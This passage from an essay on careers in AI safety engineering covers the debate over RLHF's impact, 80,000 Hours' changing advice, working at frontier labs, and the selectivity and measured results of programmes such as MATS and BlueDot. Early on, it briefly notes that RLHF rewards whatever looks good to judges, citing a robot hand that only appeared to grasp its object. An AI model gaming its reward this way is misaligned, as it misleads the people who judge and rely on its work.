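This method, usually called RLHF, became a standard part of building chatbots, so Ziegler's work mattered. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

In 2018 Ziegler argued that powerful systems would exploit the loopholes in any hand-written reward. He wanted to test ways of learning the reward on real language models as early as possible, so that there would be more time to make them work. Paul Christiano, whose ideas Ziegler had been implementing, defended this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution. He also thought the work had sped up AI only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers did nearly as well and companies would have found RLHF anyway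 once they needed it. Holding it back, he argued, might only have hidden how capable the models were and led to a more sudden jump later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which had drawn enormous investment into AI. OpenAI's own results show how valuable the method could be. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Christiano replied that ChatGPT owed more to its chat format and easy access than to RLHF. The safety benefit is also in doubt, because RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the judges, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

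The disagreement is mostly about how long other companies would have taken to develop RLHF. The idea is simple and profitable, so Christiano is probably right that they would not have taken very long. But then the safety benefits would also have come soon anyway, so the early work deserves less credit for them. It still deserves credit for whatever safety researchers learned from having the method early, which is hard to measure. GPT-3 is harder to defend in Ziegler's record, because its main result was a more capable model.

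Whether the work does good matters to anyone who chooses this path because it is supposed to be "high-impact". Ziegler's six weeks got him onto a team whose work had very large effects, but that doesn't show the effects were good. A reader of Andy Jones's *AI safety needs great engineers* asked why anyone should expect such work to reduce risk on balance, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it. Olsson had told Wiblin that joining an organisation and caring about safety "is not an impact plan", and that she didn't think her own technical work had made much difference yet. 80,000 Hours now links from her guide to a warning that working at a leading AI lab might cause harm.

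## How have the way in and 80,000 Hours' advice changed since 2018?

In its 2021 career review, 80,000 Hours still treated a PhD as the normal way into technical AI safety. It recommended starting with a machine learning PhD at a good university, though it said engineers could do without one. It gave Olsson, Ziegler and the researcher Chris Olah as examples. None of them had finished a PhD, and Olah had no degree.

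### The call for engineers

In November 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic published *AI safety needs great engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety groups had told him the same. Before GPT-3, people could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful AI. GPT-3 caused the shortage because it let them run experiments on a model that might already have some of the same problems. The experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

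Jones said that anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library should apply immediately. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which its maintainers check before accepting.) This tests a different skill from Olsson's 200 hours of reimplementing algorithms. The engineer has to find their way around a huge program that other people wrote, but may never have trained a network. Jones had meant to write a companion post on how to reach that level, but found the subject much harder than he expected.

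In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that engineers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. The second point is a little puzzling, since Olsson had asked only for an interest in the subject.

The same month, Hilton (2022) wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering* that moving into a safety engineering job without machine learning experience was easier than the organisation had previously thought. He explained that ordinary engineering had become so valuable because a single experiment on a very large network could cost millions of dollars. An engineer who made a $3 million experiment 10% cheaper would save $300,000. He recommended learning distributed systems (programs that run across many computers), numerical computing or security, whereas Olsson had recommended the key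 papers of a research subfield.

Organisations had plenty of applicants but too few exceptional engineers. Jason Clinton, a senior engineer at a large technology company, replied to Hilton that early-stage organisations had hundreds of applicants for any role. Around the same time, 500 people applied for the 30 places in Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp. Jones's post was good news mainly for people who already passed his test.

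80,000 Hours warns in its current career review, *AI safety technical research*, that these roles "can be very hard to get". It also tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some of them right now, even with no background in machine learning. These statements are compatible because applying takes little effort. 80,000 Hours blames the difficulty on a shortage of managers, which more applicants can't fix. It expects preparation to take between no time and several years, and has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

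The review still recommends the interview with Olsson and Ziegler, but its advice for people who want to lead research is closer to Gleave's position. It says that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD and that doing one is "practically the default" for that role. It also says that engineers can work their way up to leading research, and that at some large labs the two jobs are increasingly hard to tell apart.

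### Is it good to work at an AI company?

80,000 Hours has become much more worried about Olsson's advice to take a related job first and move into safety later. Hilton warned in 2022 that engineers might accidentally increase the risks by speeding up AI, though the experts he spoke to thought most non-safety projects were probably harmless. The following year 80,000 Hours published a separate article on the question, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The article, which was substantially revised in August 2024, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

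The case for working at these companies is that they have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the best colleagues, so some safety work goes better there. The experience is also very useful for later jobs. A careful company can also influence its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying the development of more capable models to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a year.

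The case against working at such a company is that nearly every job there, including in marketing and HR, helps it build powerful AI sooner and leaves less time to make it safe. Staff may also come to share their colleagues' views for social reasons, or find the pay hard to give up. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

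80,000 Hours concludes that jobs aimed directly at reducing the risks, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, can be among the best available. It advises people to avoid most others unless they really trust the company's leadership. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate.

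One expert 80,000 Hours consulted anonymously made a more interesting argument for taking a job that advances AI. About 6,000 authors had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the effort, while what they learned could make them far more useful to safety later. But the case for going straight into safety is stronger by the same arithmetic. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI, so one more would have added 1/300. An engineer at a leading company also probably speeds up AI more than the average conference author does. The argument works only if the person couldn't learn the same things elsewhere and later moves into safety. 80,000 Hours is also wary of it, though it won't rule it out completely.

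80,000 Hours discloses a connection to this debate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

There are more alternatives to leading AI companies than there were in 2018. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, and university groups. But its career review also says the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, probably at a leading AI company. The review therefore still directs readers who lack experience to the employers that 80,000 Hours warns about.

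### Three months, in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, rewrote the organisation's career guide for what The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* called "the modern AI moment". The book came out on 26 May 2026, ten years after the first edition. Part of an interview that 80,000 Hours (2026) recorded on 7 May covered how to break into AI safety in three months.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that this wasn't easy, but that he had seen many people make dramatic career changes in a matter of months. They start with a crash course on the main problems and organisations, then choose a broad kind of work and talk to as many people in it as they can. He suggested asking those people what to do next to be in the best position for the job in three months. They then apply for lots of jobs and fellowships, and use any spare time to make something they can show employers. For people who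 get no offers, he suggested spending a year or two learning a useful skill in another job, then trying again.

Some of this is close to what Olsson said in 2018, especially the advice to ask insiders before studying. The biggest difference is that Olsson was writing for people who could pass a Google software engineering interview, whereas Todd was also talking to lawyers, historians, economists and people who could run an office. He said many organisations were short of operations and communications staff. His three months include nothing like Olsson's 200 hours of practice.

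They also rest on different evidence. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), several of the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations who responded said that, outside technical AI research, a short course or fellowship could give applicants enough knowledge of AI to be hired if they were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. So Todd's timetable is most believable for jobs unlike Ziegler's, and a programmer who wants a job like his has little reason to rely on it.

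Todd's urgency came from how fast he thought AI might progress. Forecasters he respected had told him there might be a 10% chance that AI could do AI research by itself before the end of 2026. If so, someone who spent six years on a PhD might finish too late. But he thought that most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years mattered, and that younger people in particular had good reason to spend longer building skills.

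### Courses and fellowships

Ziegler needed a list of papers, a housemate and some savings. Someone starting now can get most of this from an organised programme. The usual first step is a BlueDot course on the main ideas in AI safety, the programme that leaders in the 2025 survey recommended most. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches practical engineering. Fellowships such as MATS then give people a research project and a mentor.

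Newcomers now study different things too. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a recent guide by someone who teaches on BlueDot's courses, recommends learning PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and tools for testing language models and looking inside them. It also recommends building GPT-2 from scratch, which is still Olsson's method of learning by reimplementing, but with a language model instead of an Atari player. 80,000 Hours also recommends studying language models, but still lists Achiam's Spinning Up package for reinforcement learning.

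MATS is one example of the support now available. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, it advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Its mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. This funding solves the money problem Ziegler described, but only for people who get in.

According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. About four years earlier, Redwood's bootcamp had places for 6% of its applicants. Training has expanded enormously since then, and demand seems to have grown just as fast.

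*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how one person got through the following round. The applicant, who had no machine learning experience on their CV, spent 35 to 40 hours on the application and wrote about 4,500 words of essays for nine research groups. Eight turned them down, and they gave up a place on a master's course to join the ninth, which was mentored by OpenAI's safety team. Their story is a lot like Ziegler's, including the parts that are hard to copy. The applicant had already written three research papers in other fields and was an intern at a well-known technology company.

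### Do the programmes work?

MATS has advertised that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. But MATS picks people who were already likely to get such jobs, so some would have got them anyway, and the 80% figure doesn't show how many.

Missing replies are a problem too. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents to an earlier survey were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had replied. The true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are probably more likely to answer, so the true figure may well be below 78%.

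In a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common single answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this holds only if you add up the answers about a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The answers are alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

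MATS could measure its effect better with information it already has. In summer 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants as good enough to consider, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The people near the cutoff were probably quite similar. If MATS followed both groups for three years, the difference in their careers would be much better evidence of its effect than the 80% figure.

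The evidence for other programmes is weaker. The BlueDot teacher's guide puts the chance of getting a job after its course at around 30%. But Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, a machine-written summary, says "hundreds" of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has trained now work in AI safety. Even if that means 900, it is only 13%. The 30% may refer to a particular course or include jobs outside safety. The summary also reports that over 40% of people on Anthropic's fellowship went on to full-time jobs. A fellowship also lets an employer assess people before hiring them, so the high figure could mean that Anthropic is good at choosing people it wants to hire.

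### How long does it take now?

Estimates of preparation time seem to have gone up since 2018, but they cover different things. Olsson's 200 hours covered only the main stage of study, for people who were already strong engineers. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering*, a guide from 2022, is meant to take people "from zero to hero". The BlueDot teacher's estimate of about a year includes looking for a job.

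Google DeepMind's safety team gave the figure closest to Olsson's. It said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A strong engineer may therefore need about as much study as in 2018, but the time spent applying has probably grown. It would be sensible to plan for a year, though three months may be enough.

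### When AI writes the code

All of this advice was based on the assumption that anyone who produced working code had written it themselves. But by May 2026, as Todd told 80,000 Hours, engineers were having AI agents do much of the work and then reviewing it.

Applicants can now ask a model to reimplement PPO or fix a bug in PyTorch, so passing the tests that 80,000 Hours has been passing on is much weaker evidence of their ability. 80,000 Hours' current review gives a harder version of the pull-request test in one place, with a "complex" new feature or a "very serious" bug, but keeps the older wording further down. The organisation doesn't explain the change, and a harder task helps only until models can do that too.

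The underlying skill, finding errors in code, may have become more valuable. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Todd said that each engineer had in effect become the manager of ten agents, and that people couldn't check code as fast as the agents produced it. Engineers have to catch errors like Ziegler's entropy bug, which raised no error message. Someone who has spent a week hunting for an error like that is more likely to notice the next one. So writing a few algorithms by hand is still good training, though the code itself will no longer impress an employer much.

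MATS has changed what it tests. Its earlier rounds used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. In two of the rounds, a successful applicant had outscored an unsuccessful one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS's overall analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

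That may go too far. Mentors rated only people who had got in, most of whom had done well on the test. Among people with similar scores, the test will look useless even if it effectively screened out weak programmers.

In 2026 MATS switched to a custom test. The successful autumn applicant had to write checks on a language model's output, with help from an AI assistant they found "frustratingly stupid". They scored 435 out of 600, apparently among the lower results, but still got in. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists what else the programme assessed that summer, including research taste (judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) and how much applicants had engaged with AI safety.

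For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, the summer 2026 score was

$$0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$ is research skill, $S$ is soft skills, and $T$ is technical ability, made up of 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Software engineering therefore counted for only 10.5% of the total, and machine learning engineering for 17.5%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field, which might well have included Ziegler's work on file systems. A great programmer with no research experience would have struggled. But MATS trains researchers, and a company hiring engineers might use very different weights.

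The BlueDot teacher warns that fellowships such as ARENA and MATS still often hold coding interviews in which applicants have to write good code without AI, even though hardly anyone works that way any more. Applicants should ask what a test allows before practising for it.

It's harder to tell what will happen to beginners. Todd expected many organisations to end up with more managers and perhaps fewer junior staff, which would make Ziegler's route harder to follow. Some junior positions still exist. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)* (2026) offered interns a mentor and the chance to argue for their own experiments. That differs from the job Ziegler took in 2018, in which he mostly implemented other people's ideas.
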